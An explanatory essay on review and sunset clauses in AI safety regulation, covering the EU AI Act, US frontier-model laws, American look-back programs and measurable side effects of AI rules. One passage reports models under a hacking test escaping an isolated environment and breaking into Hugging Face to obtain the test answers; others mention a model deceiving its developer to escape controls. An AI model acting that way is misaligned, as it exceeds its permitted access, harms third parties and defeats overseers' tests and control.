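# Retrospective review and sunset clauses in AI safety regulation

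## What retrospective review and sunset clauses are

Retrospective review examines an existing rule's actual effects to help decide whether to keep, change or repeal it. Officials also call it a look-back or, in the European Union, an ex-post review. It differs from prospective analysis, in which regulators estimate a rule's costs and benefits before adopting it. A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless someone renews it. Both devices predate AI regulation. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) traces sunset clauses from English statutes of 1500 to modern tax, counter-terrorism and pandemic laws. It also explains that they appeal to legislators in fields such as genetics and AI, where the science moves quickly and there is often too little evidence to justify a permanent rule.

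The residents of a block of flats might, for example, ban bicycles from the hallway because they fear that someone will trip over one in a fire. If the ban has a review clause, the residents' committee must look at it again next June, but the ban stays if the committee forgets, or if it meets, finds the ban a nuisance and does nothing. If the ban has a sunset clause instead, it ends next June unless the residents vote to keep it. A conditional sunset takes effect only if a stated condition is met, such as the committee missing its June review.

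The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), a British official commentary, make the same distinction. A sunset provision makes legislation "cease to have effect at a particular point in time", while a review provision requires a person to review how effective the legislation is. The British government had announced in March 2011 that it would combine the two. In the ministerial statement, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd March 2011* (2011), ministers took on a duty to review new business regulation within five years, and some rules would also expire. Each review would cover whether the rule met its original objectives, whether the country still needed it and whether ministers could improve it, but would not directly cover the rule's other effects.

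These terms are used more loosely in practice than their definitions suggest. The White House's April 2025 executive order *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* uses "Conditional Sunset Date" for the date on which an energy regulation lapses unless the agency extends it. This is close to an ordinary sunset, with the agency deciding on renewal. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) found that 32 of 34 recent EU laws contained a review clause, but that the EU institutions had no common definition of one. A review clause could therefore lead to a full evaluation of a law's results or to a short report on how member states had applied it.

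Review clauses and sunset clauses are two tools of adaptive regulation. Adaptive regulation is designed from the start to be revised as evidence arrives, with planned monitoring, triggers and routes for change.

### The AI safety rules in question

The most extensive AI law is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Uuk, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, 2026). Providers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Heavier duties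 for high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring and welfare decisions, start later. For many of them the date is now 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The Illinois law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires developers to publish their safety practices and report significant incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it also goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)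 reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later.

### Acting on forecasts

Legislators wrote all of these rules before they could know much about how the rules would work. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, explains why this is normal. Information about a new technology is scarce, and the technology keeps changing. It may also carry a small chance of extreme harm or benefit. People react to the rule itself, for instance by finding ways around it, so even a good forecast of the technology would not reliably predict the rule's effects.

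In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser compare waiting for better information to letting pollution run its course before anyone cleans up. They also see risks in acting early. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would die for lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded. They propose acting early and then revising the rules. But they also observe that political agreement is hard to win and that institutions favour stability, so governments are bad at the revision this approach requires.

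A regulator who acts on a forecast can err in two ways. The rule may stop protecting people because the danger has moved somewhere it does not reach, or its side effects may do more harm than it prevents. The reasons EU legislators gave for amending the AI Act in 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, come close to an example of each. They wrote in the preamble to European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that AI tools for making intimate images of people without consent had spread since the Act's adoption and that the Act needed an explicit ban. They also loosened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, on the grounds that it had created an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and did not suit every company. The second example is weaker because the legislators cited stakeholders' experience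 and unspecified data on the burden, which do not show that the duty did more harm than good.

### From an effect to a changed rule

Catching either error takes five steps, and a bad rule can survive if any one of them fails. First, someone must observe what is happening. Suppose the residents who lost the hallway now chain their bicycles in the street, and thieves take one every other month. Each theft looks like bad luck, and only a yearly count would show a pattern. A committee that records only accidents in the hallway will never make that count. The thefts are a slow-emerging effect, an unintended result that builds up over months or years and can't be seen in any single incident. Legislators often neglect this step too. The European Court of Auditors found that 29 of 102 EU laws had no clause requiring member states to monitor how the law was working.

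The second step is to attribute the effect to the rule. Thefts may have risen across the whole neighbourhood, so the committee needs to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the ban. It might get this estimate from a similar building next door that still allows bicycles inside. Next, a review needs a trigger, which can be a date, an event such as a fire, or a measured threshold such as the fifth stolen bicycle. The reviewers must then reach a decision. Finally, someone with the authority must change the rule or let it lapse. This may not be the committee, since the landlord has to agree if the ban is part of the lease.

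The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel's *Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses a similar sequence to judge how adaptive EU digital laws are. Its framework covers the capacity to observe a law's performance, the triggers for revision, the routes for change and the institutions that learn from the results. It does not treat attribution separately, which is a gap because a regulator can collect a great deal of data about a market without learning which changes the rule caused.

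### Why broad wording cannot replace revision

Legislators might hope to avoid this work by writing rules broad enough to cover future developments. Schrepel calls this "future-proof" regulation, and his main evidence against it is the drafting of the AI Act.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, placing heavy duties on software for screening job applicants but not on spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, although its categories did not depend on any particular technique and so should have outlasted changes in the technology. The same model can suggest a medical diagnosis, write a story and produce computer code, and its risk category changes with each use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according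 to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The European Parliament adopted a text with separate rules for such models in June 2023. Several large member states resisted, and the two sides settled only in December, after a 36-hour negotiation.

The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models that applies regardless of their intended purpose. Its strictest duties depend on capability. The law presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes. Schrepel regards the chapter as replacing the Act's design, a change that even a generous reading of the 2021 text could not have achieved.

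Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned on these provisions, disputes part of the story. The institute and others had warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI, so Uuk says ChatGPT only made a known problem impossible to ignore. The documentary record supports his timing. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, proposed that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" and should trigger no duties on their own, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, the French presidency reversed this and brought many of these systems into scope, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records.

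Uuk is right about who noticed what and when, but the earlier history strengthens the case against broad drafting. The Slovenian text applied the purpose-based wording literally and so treated the most flexible systems as outside the law. Even negotiators who saw the gap a year ahead had to write new articles to close it.

Schrepel also claims that the repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft, and that an adopted law would have been too hard to change. This is less certain. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 and it was in force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so EU legislators can amend an adopted law in about eight months. But those amendments were targeted changes to deadlines, duties and prohibitions. General-purpose models had required a new structure, and how long that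 would have taken after adoption is unknown.

Broad wording can also cover more than it should. The original Act treated certain AI systems as high-risk if they were a "safety component" of a product. In 2026, legislators decided that the definition was unclear and could cover systems that posed no danger, so they narrowed it to exclude, among other things, software that only adds convenience or improves performance.

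### The legal-certainty objection

Rules that change easily can weaken legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. Schrepel advocates adaptive regulation but accepts that a regulator who could alter rules at will might enforce them arbitrarily. Businesses tend to express the concern in terms of investment. At one stage of the AI Act negotiations, the Council wanted to leave part of the high-risk definition to a later implementing act, a Commission measure that settles how a law applies without amending it. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that companies could not plan while they waited. The law firm McCarter & English similarly warned in *New Executive Order Seeks to Sunset Key Energy Regulations* (2025) that uncertainty from expiry dates for American energy rules could discourage investment in infrastructure.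 Both are predictions, one from an interested party and the other from a firm that advises businesses, and neither measures investment that companies held back.

The objection probably applies more to sunset clauses than to review clauses. A company still knows which rule it must follow after a missed review, but an approaching expiry date leaves it unsure whether there will be a rule. Molloy and colleagues nevertheless hold that a sunset clause can support legal certainty if drafters word it clearly and attach a substantive review.

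A law without an expiry date can be unpredictable too. Many of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 legislators agreed to delay them, and the amendment took effect six days before the deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, while those that had waited had taken the risk that there would be no delay. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on readiness, but legislators chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they don't move if the technical standards that companies need are late again.

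One compromise is to make only some parts of a law easy to change. Under EU law, the Commission can amend non-essential parts of a law through a delegated act, but changes to essential parts need a new legislative procedure in Parliament and the Council. Schrepel notes that the Commission can amend annexes to the AI Act this way, but not the Act's definition of an AI system. Companies can therefore rely on the core of the Act. But if ChatGPT had arrived after the Act was adopted, the same limit would have stopped the Commission from fixing the Act's purpose-based design on its own.

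## Why American look-back programs changed few rules

American federal agencies can amend many of their own rules without going back to Congress, and every administration since Jimmy Carter's has told them to look for rules that need changing. Agencies amended some rules each time, but the changes were few compared with the number of new rules, and agencies seldom measured what an old rule had done. None of these programs dealt with AI, but they show what agencies tend to do when ordered to review their own rules.

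### From Carter to Obama

In March 1978 President Carter signed Executive Order 12044, which required agencies to review their rules periodically. Agencies had to choose which rules to review by considering complaints, burdens, overlap with other rules and the time since the last evaluation. The order also required agencies to plan, before publishing a significant new rule, how they would evaluate it. No later order up to 2020 repeated this requirement, according to *The Role of Public Participation in Retrospective Review of Regulations* (Pérez and Prasad, 2020).

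In 1981 Ronald Reagan added a requirement that a rule's benefits should outweigh its costs, and put Vice President George Bush in charge of a task force to find rules that duplicated or contradicted one another. As president in 1992, Bush ordered a 90-day halt to new rules and a review of old ones. The halt freed staff for the review, but some agencies said that 90 days was too short to review significant rules thoroughly. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 again required periodic reviews, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) described their results as not "very impressive". Under George W. Bush, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked the public to nominate rules for reform, and agencies began revising about 100 of them.

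In *Learning from Experience* (2014), the Harvard economist Joseph Aldy reviewed this history for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. He found that every program had removed or updated some rules, but he could not tell how many of those changes agencies would have made anyway. He also found that the presidents had mostly been looking for burdens to cut.

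A search for burdens will miss rules that ought to be stricter. In 1990 Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide to stop acid rain. Researchers later found that the same cuts had large health benefits, by one estimate worth about 100 times the cost of compliance. Aldy argues that a proper look-back would have led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ask Congress for the power to tighten the cap.

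Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563, of January 2011, was broader in its wording. It gave agencies 120 days to send OMB a plan for reviewing their significant rules, and it allowed them to "modify, streamline, expand, or repeal" what they reviewed. A second order that July encouraged independent regulatory agencies, which the White House controls less directly, to do the same. But a third order, in 2012, again put savings first by telling agencies to give priority to changes that would save measurable amounts of money or paperwork. Agencies had to report their progress every January and July.

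### The numbers under Executive Order 13563

The most favourable figures come from *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO examined the plans and progress reports of 22 agencies, which had listed a total of 665 reviews. By the end of August 2013, about two years after most of the final plans appeared, the agencies had finished 246 of these, or 37 percent. They amended the federal code of regulations after 225 reviews, took some other step (such as changing guidance) after 18, and decided to do nothing after three.

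Agencies changed a rule after nine reviews in ten, but these changes were a small share of their rulemaking. According to a 2017 analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, the same 22 agencies issued 7,644 rules over the same period, and the 225 amendments made up 2.9 percent of them. For the whole program, Brookings assumed that each of the 800 completed reviews counted by OMB had produced a rule. Even on that assumption, reviews accounted for only 3.6 percent of the 21,991 rules that agencies issued.

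These percentages are rough because GAO counted reviews, and one review can cover several rules or lead to no new rule. The State Department, for example, finished 31 reviews in a period when it issued only 22 rules. The totals also include thousands of minor rules, so even a small percentage could include important changes.

Brookings tested that possibility on a later batch of reviews. In July 2016 the agencies listed 459 initiatives, most of them new since GAO's count, and by April 2017 they had turned 238 into final rules. OMB classed 34 of these (14 percent) as "major", a label mainly for rules with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, compared with 2 percent of all federal rules from 2008 to 2015. The reviews thus produced more than their share of important rules. But the label covers both savings and new costs, and some critics complained that agencies were using their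 review plans to add requirements.

Aldy started instead with all the major rules in OMB's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress. For each one, he checked whether the agency had presented it as a result of the look-back and whether the agency had planned to evaluate it later.

| Major rules in the two reports | Number | Resulting from review | With a plan for later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies, 2014 report | 24 | 2 | 0 |
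| Executive agencies, 2013 report | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Executive agencies, rules that mainly transfer money, both reports | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Independent agencies, both reports | 39 | 0 | 0 |

Aldy used the top two rows to conclude that no more than about 10 percent of recent economically significant rules came from review. Across all 134 rules, the share is 6 percent. Aldy acknowledges that the program was young and that large rules take longer to write, but the Brookings data suggest that the share did not grow much. The 34 major rules from the later reviews equal about 5 percent of the 665 major rules issued from 2008 to 2015, although the periods do not match and the 34 exclude rules from the earlier reviews. Timing does little to explain the zeros in the last column, since an agency can write an evaluation plan into any new rule.

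### Why most reviewed rules changed

Agencies chose which rules to review. An agency that reviews only the rules it already plans to change will change nearly all of them and leave the rest of its rules as they are.

Aldy found signs of this in a sample of 37 rules, made up of the first five that each of eight departments and agencies had listed in 2012 (one department had listed only two). By September 2014 the agencies had issued final rules on 25 of them, and only 14 of the 25 mentioned the look-back. Aldy infers that some of the others were already in progress. The lack of a mention is weak evidence by itself, because the staff who wrote a rule may not have talked to the staff who ran the look-back. Other cases are clearer. The Department of Energy, for example, listed updates to its appliance efficiency standards, which it reviews every six years anyway. The deadlines encouraged agencies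 to list changes that were easy or nearly finished, because they had only 120 days to produce a plan and had to report progress every six months.

GAO's counting method raised the rate further. GAO treated a review as complete only when the agency had taken its final action, which could be a decision to leave the rule alone. If a review found a fault that the agency had not yet fixed, GAO counted the review among the 419 unfinished ones.

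Few of the reviews measured a rule's actual effects. Aldy found that the vast majority of progress reports gave no sign of a formal analysis of what a rule had cost or achieved in practice. Agencies quantified savings in 38 of GAO's 246 cases, often from reduced paperwork, but these figures were forecasts. One of the best-known changes, which Obama praised in his 2012 State of the Union address, exempted dairy farmers' milk containers from the EPA's spill-prevention rules. The EPA expected the exemption to save the industry about $150 million a year, but the legal scholar Cary Coglianese doubted that figure.

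Nobody knows how many of these changes the order caused. It applied to all executive agencies at once, leaving no similar agencies for comparison, and Aldy calls the counterfactual "unknown and unknowable". Brookings answers that a program deserves some credit for reviving stalled proposals, even if the ideas were old. That is fair, but finishing old proposals does not help an agency find problems it has not yet noticed.

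### Ten-year reviews under section 610

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 gives agencies less choice. An agency must review a rule within ten years of adopting it if the rule has a significant economic impact on many small businesses or other small entities. The agency must consider whether the rule is still necessary, what complaints people have made about it, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other rules, and how much technology and the economy have changed.

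GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) reported that mandatory reviews, such as those under section 610, most often ended with no change to the rule, even though agencies cannot leave awkward rules off the section 610 list. The auditors studied nine agencies that had completed over 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Agencies said that discretionary reviews, which they start themselves after a petition, say, or a change in technology, led to action more often. In December 2006 the EPA listed 64 changes to existing rules, and 63 of them were discretionary.

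Part of the reason is that agencies had already amended some rules before reviewing them. The Agricultural Marketing Service, a branch of the agriculture department, completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed nothing. In nine of the reports, it said it had already amended the rules "numerous times" before the review fell due. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, an academic paper, criticises calls for more look-backs because they assume that agencies are not already revising their rules in the light of experience. If the paper is right, a review that changes nothing can be a sign that the agency has kept its rules up to date.

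GAO's comparison is also biased. Agencies often kept no record of discretionary reviews, and some told the auditors that they usually wrote up the results only if the rule changed. Discretionary reviews that led to no change would then be missing from the comparison. The evidence that mandatory reviews seldom changed rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that discretionary reviews changed them more often.

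Many of the required reviews never took place. Michael See's law review article *Willful Blindness* examined section 610 from 1997 to 2005 and concluded that the very low rate of review was the main problem. It also found that agencies were unsure when a review was due, and that when they did act, they often increased the burden on small businesses. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) had already reported that agencies interpreted the requirement differently. *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* (2022), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, looked at six major rules from fiscal year 2012 that fell under section 610. Only one had been reviewed, and the EPA left it unchanged. The sample is tiny, and the ten-year review period may not quite have ended for every rule.

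Section 610 reviews can also miss effects that emerge slowly. According to Aldy, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, review only the rules that they expected to affect small businesses significantly when they wrote them. If a rule turns out to have a large effect that nobody predicted, the agencies don't review it under Section 610.

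GAO did find one mandatory program that led to changes. A 1996 law requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and other financial regulators to look for outdated or burdensome requirements every ten years. FDIC officials credited these reviews with at least four rule changes. The regulators also sent Congress more than 180 proposals to change the law, and Congress then reduced burdens on the financial sector in nine areas. This is a single case, and the program's purpose was to cut burdens, but it suggests that a mandatory review can lead to changes when reviewers take their findings to the people who can act on them.

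### The causes and the evidence for them

The literature offers half a dozen explanations for this record, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-documented reason is that agencies did not collect the data a review would need. Five of the nine agencies that GAO questioned for its 2014 report named this as a barrier. In 2007 officials had told GAO that they often lacked a baseline, a record of how things stood before the rule. *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* (2015), from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, examined 22 high-priority rules that agencies had proposed in 2014. None had a plan for review, and only 36 percent had a numerical measure of success. When EPA economists tried to work out what five earlier rules had cost, they found too little public data for four of them and had to consult industry experts.

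The Paperwork Reduction Act also hinders reviews, because an agency needs OMB's approval to collect information from ten or more parties. EPA officials said that getting this approval took longer than the schedule for their yearly reviews of water-pollution standards allowed.

A review can show how well a rule worked when the regulator has good data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required an extra brake light on cars in 1983, drawing on a study that had fitted the light to randomly chosen vehicles. Its 1998 review, which Pérez and Prasad describe, found that the light had reduced injuries and damage by less than 5 percent, far below the 33 percent in the original analysis. But missing data better explain why reviews were shallow than why rules stayed the same, since agencies made most of their 225 amendments without measuring any outcomes.

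Agencies also judge their own work. Officials may have a stake in rules they wrote and worry that changing one looks like admitting a mistake. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives two examples. OSHA would remove paperwork only if workers lost no protection. The EPA wanted pesticide makers to supply results from both old animal tests and new tests on human cells indefinitely before it would consider dropping the old ones. A critic of regulation chose these examples, and both agencies could defend their positions as ordinary caution.

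Agencies that review their own rules do sometimes change them. The Labor Department's office for employee benefits changed virtually all of its own rules that it reviewed, after either the office or the businesses it regulates had pointed out a problem. Self-review may therefore do more to steer agencies towards changes that leave their mission alone, as the Cato Institute expects, than to prevent change altogether. Aldy recommends giving reviews to officials who neither wrote nor enforce the rule, but he does not compare how often inside and outside reviewers change similar rules.

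Agencies face few consequences for skipping a review. American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* lists this among the reasons for Section 610's poor results. Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) warned that agencies were unlikely to conduct many more reviews without tracking, oversight and real enforcement. Under Obama's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs planned 17 reviews, had finished none by August 2013 and listed none in July 2016.

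New rules, by contrast, often come with deadlines from Congress or the courts. After Congress required new safety rules in response to several mining accidents in 2006, the mine-safety regulator stopped looking for a contractor to help prioritize its reviews and carried out fewer of them that year. This is good evidence about why reviews did not take place, but weaker evidence about why completed reviews left rules unchanged, because an agency that fears a penalty for missing a review can satisfy the law with a hasty one. Automatic expiry would be a harsher consequence, since the agency would lose the rule.

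The work of amending a rule is another obstacle, because an agency generally has to issue a new rule, with its own analysis and public consultation. OSHA's review of a 1988 standard for mechanical presses found that companies had never been able to use it because it required a form of validation that was not available to them. When GAO reported on the case in 2007, OSHA was still exploring how to revise the standard.

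All nine agencies in GAO's 2007 study called the lack of time and staff the most critical barrier to reviews, and seven of the nine in the 2014 study named competing priorities. The answers are consistent, but agencies have an interest in saying that they need more staff, and only a few tracked what their reviews cost. Officials were also talking mainly about the effort of reviewing a rule. It is plausible that the cost of a new rulemaking stops agencies from acting on what they find, but this is mostly an inference. Agencies cannot change some rules because a statute requires them, and only Congress can change the statute.

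The evidence is thinnest for the idea that firms prefer to keep old rules they have already paid to comply with. The idea is plausible because much of a rule's cost falls at the start, changing it brings new costs, and a demanding rule can keep out competitors who have not yet paid. The Cato Institute quotes a retired compliance manager who said that "nothing good can come from opening up an old regulation". However, GAO found in 2007 that petitions, often from regulated firms, were a major reason for reviews at almost all of the nine agencies it examined. Firms may ask for relief from costs they still pay but not from those they have already paid, though neither Cato nor GAO tested this.

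Public interest was low. Brookings cites 3,107 comments on the review plans of seven large agencies, an average of 444 each, whereas a single EPA rule on greenhouse gases drew more than four million. Even that average overstates the interest in most agencies' plans. In a breakdown for ten agencies that Pérez and Prasad reproduce, the agriculture department and the EPA received about 2,900 of some 3,200 comments, and half of the agencies received 42 or fewer.

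The effect of this silence is less certain. The EPA proposed to stop requiring petrol stations to capture fuel vapour at the pump, because newer cars captured it themselves, and estimated that this would save $87 million a year. It received only 30 comments and adopted the change anyway. Officials told GAO that petitions and meetings with informed groups were more useful than general comments. Low interest is most harmful where an agency treats silence as proof that a rule works. The Small Business Administration told GAO in 2007 that it did no further analysis in a section 610 review if nobody commented on the rule. People harmed by an effect that emerges slowly may not know that a rule caused it, so their silence is poor evidence that the rule is harmless.

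### "Complete failure" or "credible but small"

Brookings tested the charge that Obama's look-back program was a "complete failure" and concluded that it was "a credible but small component" of the administration's rulemaking. Andrew Grossman, the critic it cites, had made the slightly weaker claim that the program was "an almost complete failure".

If the aim was to change rules, Brookings has the stronger argument. Agencies made more than 400 amendments over six years, which is not an almost complete failure even if half of them would have happened anyway. A few were large. The health department expected its simpler requirements for hospitals and other health care providers to save more than $5 billion over five years.

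Grossman's phrase is more accurate if the aim was to learn what rules do. Only three of the nine agencies in GAO's 2014 study said that they often checked whether their rules were delivering the intended benefits at the expected cost, and a few officials saw no use in redoing old estimates when deciding about individual rules. This second failure, the failure to learn what rules do, is more serious for AI rules because regulators had little evidence when they wrote them, and a program that mainly trims paperwork would not supply it.

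### The two-for-one order

Donald Trump's first administration gave agencies a stronger reason to review old rules. Executive Order 13771, signed in January 2017, required an agency to repeal two existing rules for every new one it issued, and limited the added cost of new rules to zero for that fiscal year. A second order, in February, required each agency to appoint a regulatory reform officer and set up a task force to recommend rules for repeal or change.

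An agency that wanted a new rule now had to search its old ones first. Brookings noted soon afterwards that Obama's reviews had come nowhere near a two-to-one ratio, and saw the order as a chance to test whether a stronger incentive would work. Pérez and Prasad reported in 2020 that some scholars expected the order to force agencies to conduct retrospective reviews. Neither work measured whether the incentive led agencies to learn more about their rules.

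Aldy had criticised the underlying idea in 2014, when Congress was considering similar bills that would have made agencies offset the cost of each new rule. Such a scheme counts costs and ignores benefits. If an old rule and a proposed one would each do more good than harm, the public is best off with both, but the agency has to give up the old one to get the new one. The scheme also needs reliable figures for what existing rules cost, and few exist because agencies have rarely measured costs after a rule took effect. It rewards an agency for finding an expensive rule to repeal, but not for finding one that no longer protects people and needs tightening.

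## How slow side effects of AI rules can be detected

American agencies often could not tell what an old rule had done because nobody had collected the data. AI regulators can still avoid this problem if they decide early what to count, because a slow effect shows up only as a change from an earlier figure. The table lists six side effects an AI safety rule could plausibly have. The weights in the last row are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

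| Possible side effect | How a rule could cause it | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained just under a compute threshold | Heavier duties start at a fixed amount of training compute, so developers stop short of it | Unusually many models just below the threshold and few just above it |
| Risky use kept inside the company | Duties start at release, so a developer uses its strongest model internally and releases it late or never | A longer gap between a model's first internal use and its release |
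| Developers optimising for the required test | Passing one known test is cheaper than making a model safer in general | Better scores on the required test but not on new, unpublished tests of the same thing |
| Less candid safety reports | Regulators and litigants can use an admission against the company | Company reports mention fewer faults than outside evaluators find in the same models |
| Fewer small developers | Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms | Fewer start-ups and more closures than in similar fields or countries |
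| Fewer open-weight releases | A developer cannot recall or monitor copies of a model once it has published the weights, so it may avoid the legal risk | A falling share of new models with published weights |

Most of the rules are new or have not yet taken effect, so all six are largely conjecture about what AI rules have done. Related evidence supports some of them better than others.

*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) predicts that developers will experiment around the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and split large models into several products that each stay close to it. The paper gives no data, and it wrongly says that the Act has no provision for updating the threshold, which the Commission can change by delegated act. But thresholds have had similar effects in other fields. French firms, for example, cluster at 49 employees because several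 duties under labour law start at 50. A cluster of AI models just below the threshold would be harder to interpret, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some models would fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. A sharp drop in the number of models exactly at the threshold would therefore be better evidence of avoidance than a general decline in training compute.

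There is good evidence that AI companies use models internally in risky ways, but not that regulation encourages them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated computing environment with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases, and think the gap may grow. But companies also hold models back for other reasons, such as testing them or using them to speed up their own research, so a reviewer would need to know how long companies held models back before the rule took effect.

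Optimising for a required test is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the legal scholar Noam Kolt quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an extreme case, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it ran. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI developer could get a similar result without cheating, by training a model on material that resembles the test. It is not yet known whether developers will respond to legally required safety tests in this way.

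The argument that reports may become less candid is based on companies' incentives. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company only has to report what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company gains by doing fewer of them or doing them less thoroughly. They do not measure whether this has happened.

In 2026, EU legislators acted to reduce the burden on smaller companies. They loosened the duty on staff training and created a category of "small mid-cap" companies, with fewer than 750 employees and limits on turnover or assets, which received tailored caps on penalties, according to Orrick. These changes are evidence that legislators considered the burden serious, but they don't measure how many firms closed or never opened. The effect on open-weight releases is the most speculative of the six, because developers also withhold weights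 for commercial reasons, and a fall in the share of models released with open weights wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

### What incident reports collect

The best-known source of new data about AI is mandatory incident reporting. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities forward every report to the European Commission.

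The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to file these reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". But few reports are likely to arrive before the postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027. For systems built into products such as toys and medical devices, the duties start in August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

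Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission has published a template for the reports.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to CounselStack's copy of the text, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also send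 reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary every year.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena note that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that even the attack on Hugging Face arguably fell outside the definition. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

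Incident reporting systems miss gradual change partly because a report needs an event with a date. A developer that releases its models a little later each year has no such event to report. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also require a likely causal link between the incident and an AI system, but a side effect of regulation is caused by the rule, and the form has no place to record that. The reports also come mainly from the companies whose behaviour may have changed. A developer that keeps its model below the EU's compute threshold will usually also avoid the reporting duty that applies to the most capable models, so the data will omit the models a reviewer would most like to count.

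One part of SB 53 requires regular reporting, whether or not an event has occurred. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Over time, these summaries could show risky use building up inside companies. Their main weakness is the one Arnold and Llerena identified, since the summaries cover only the assessments a company chooses to make.

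### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

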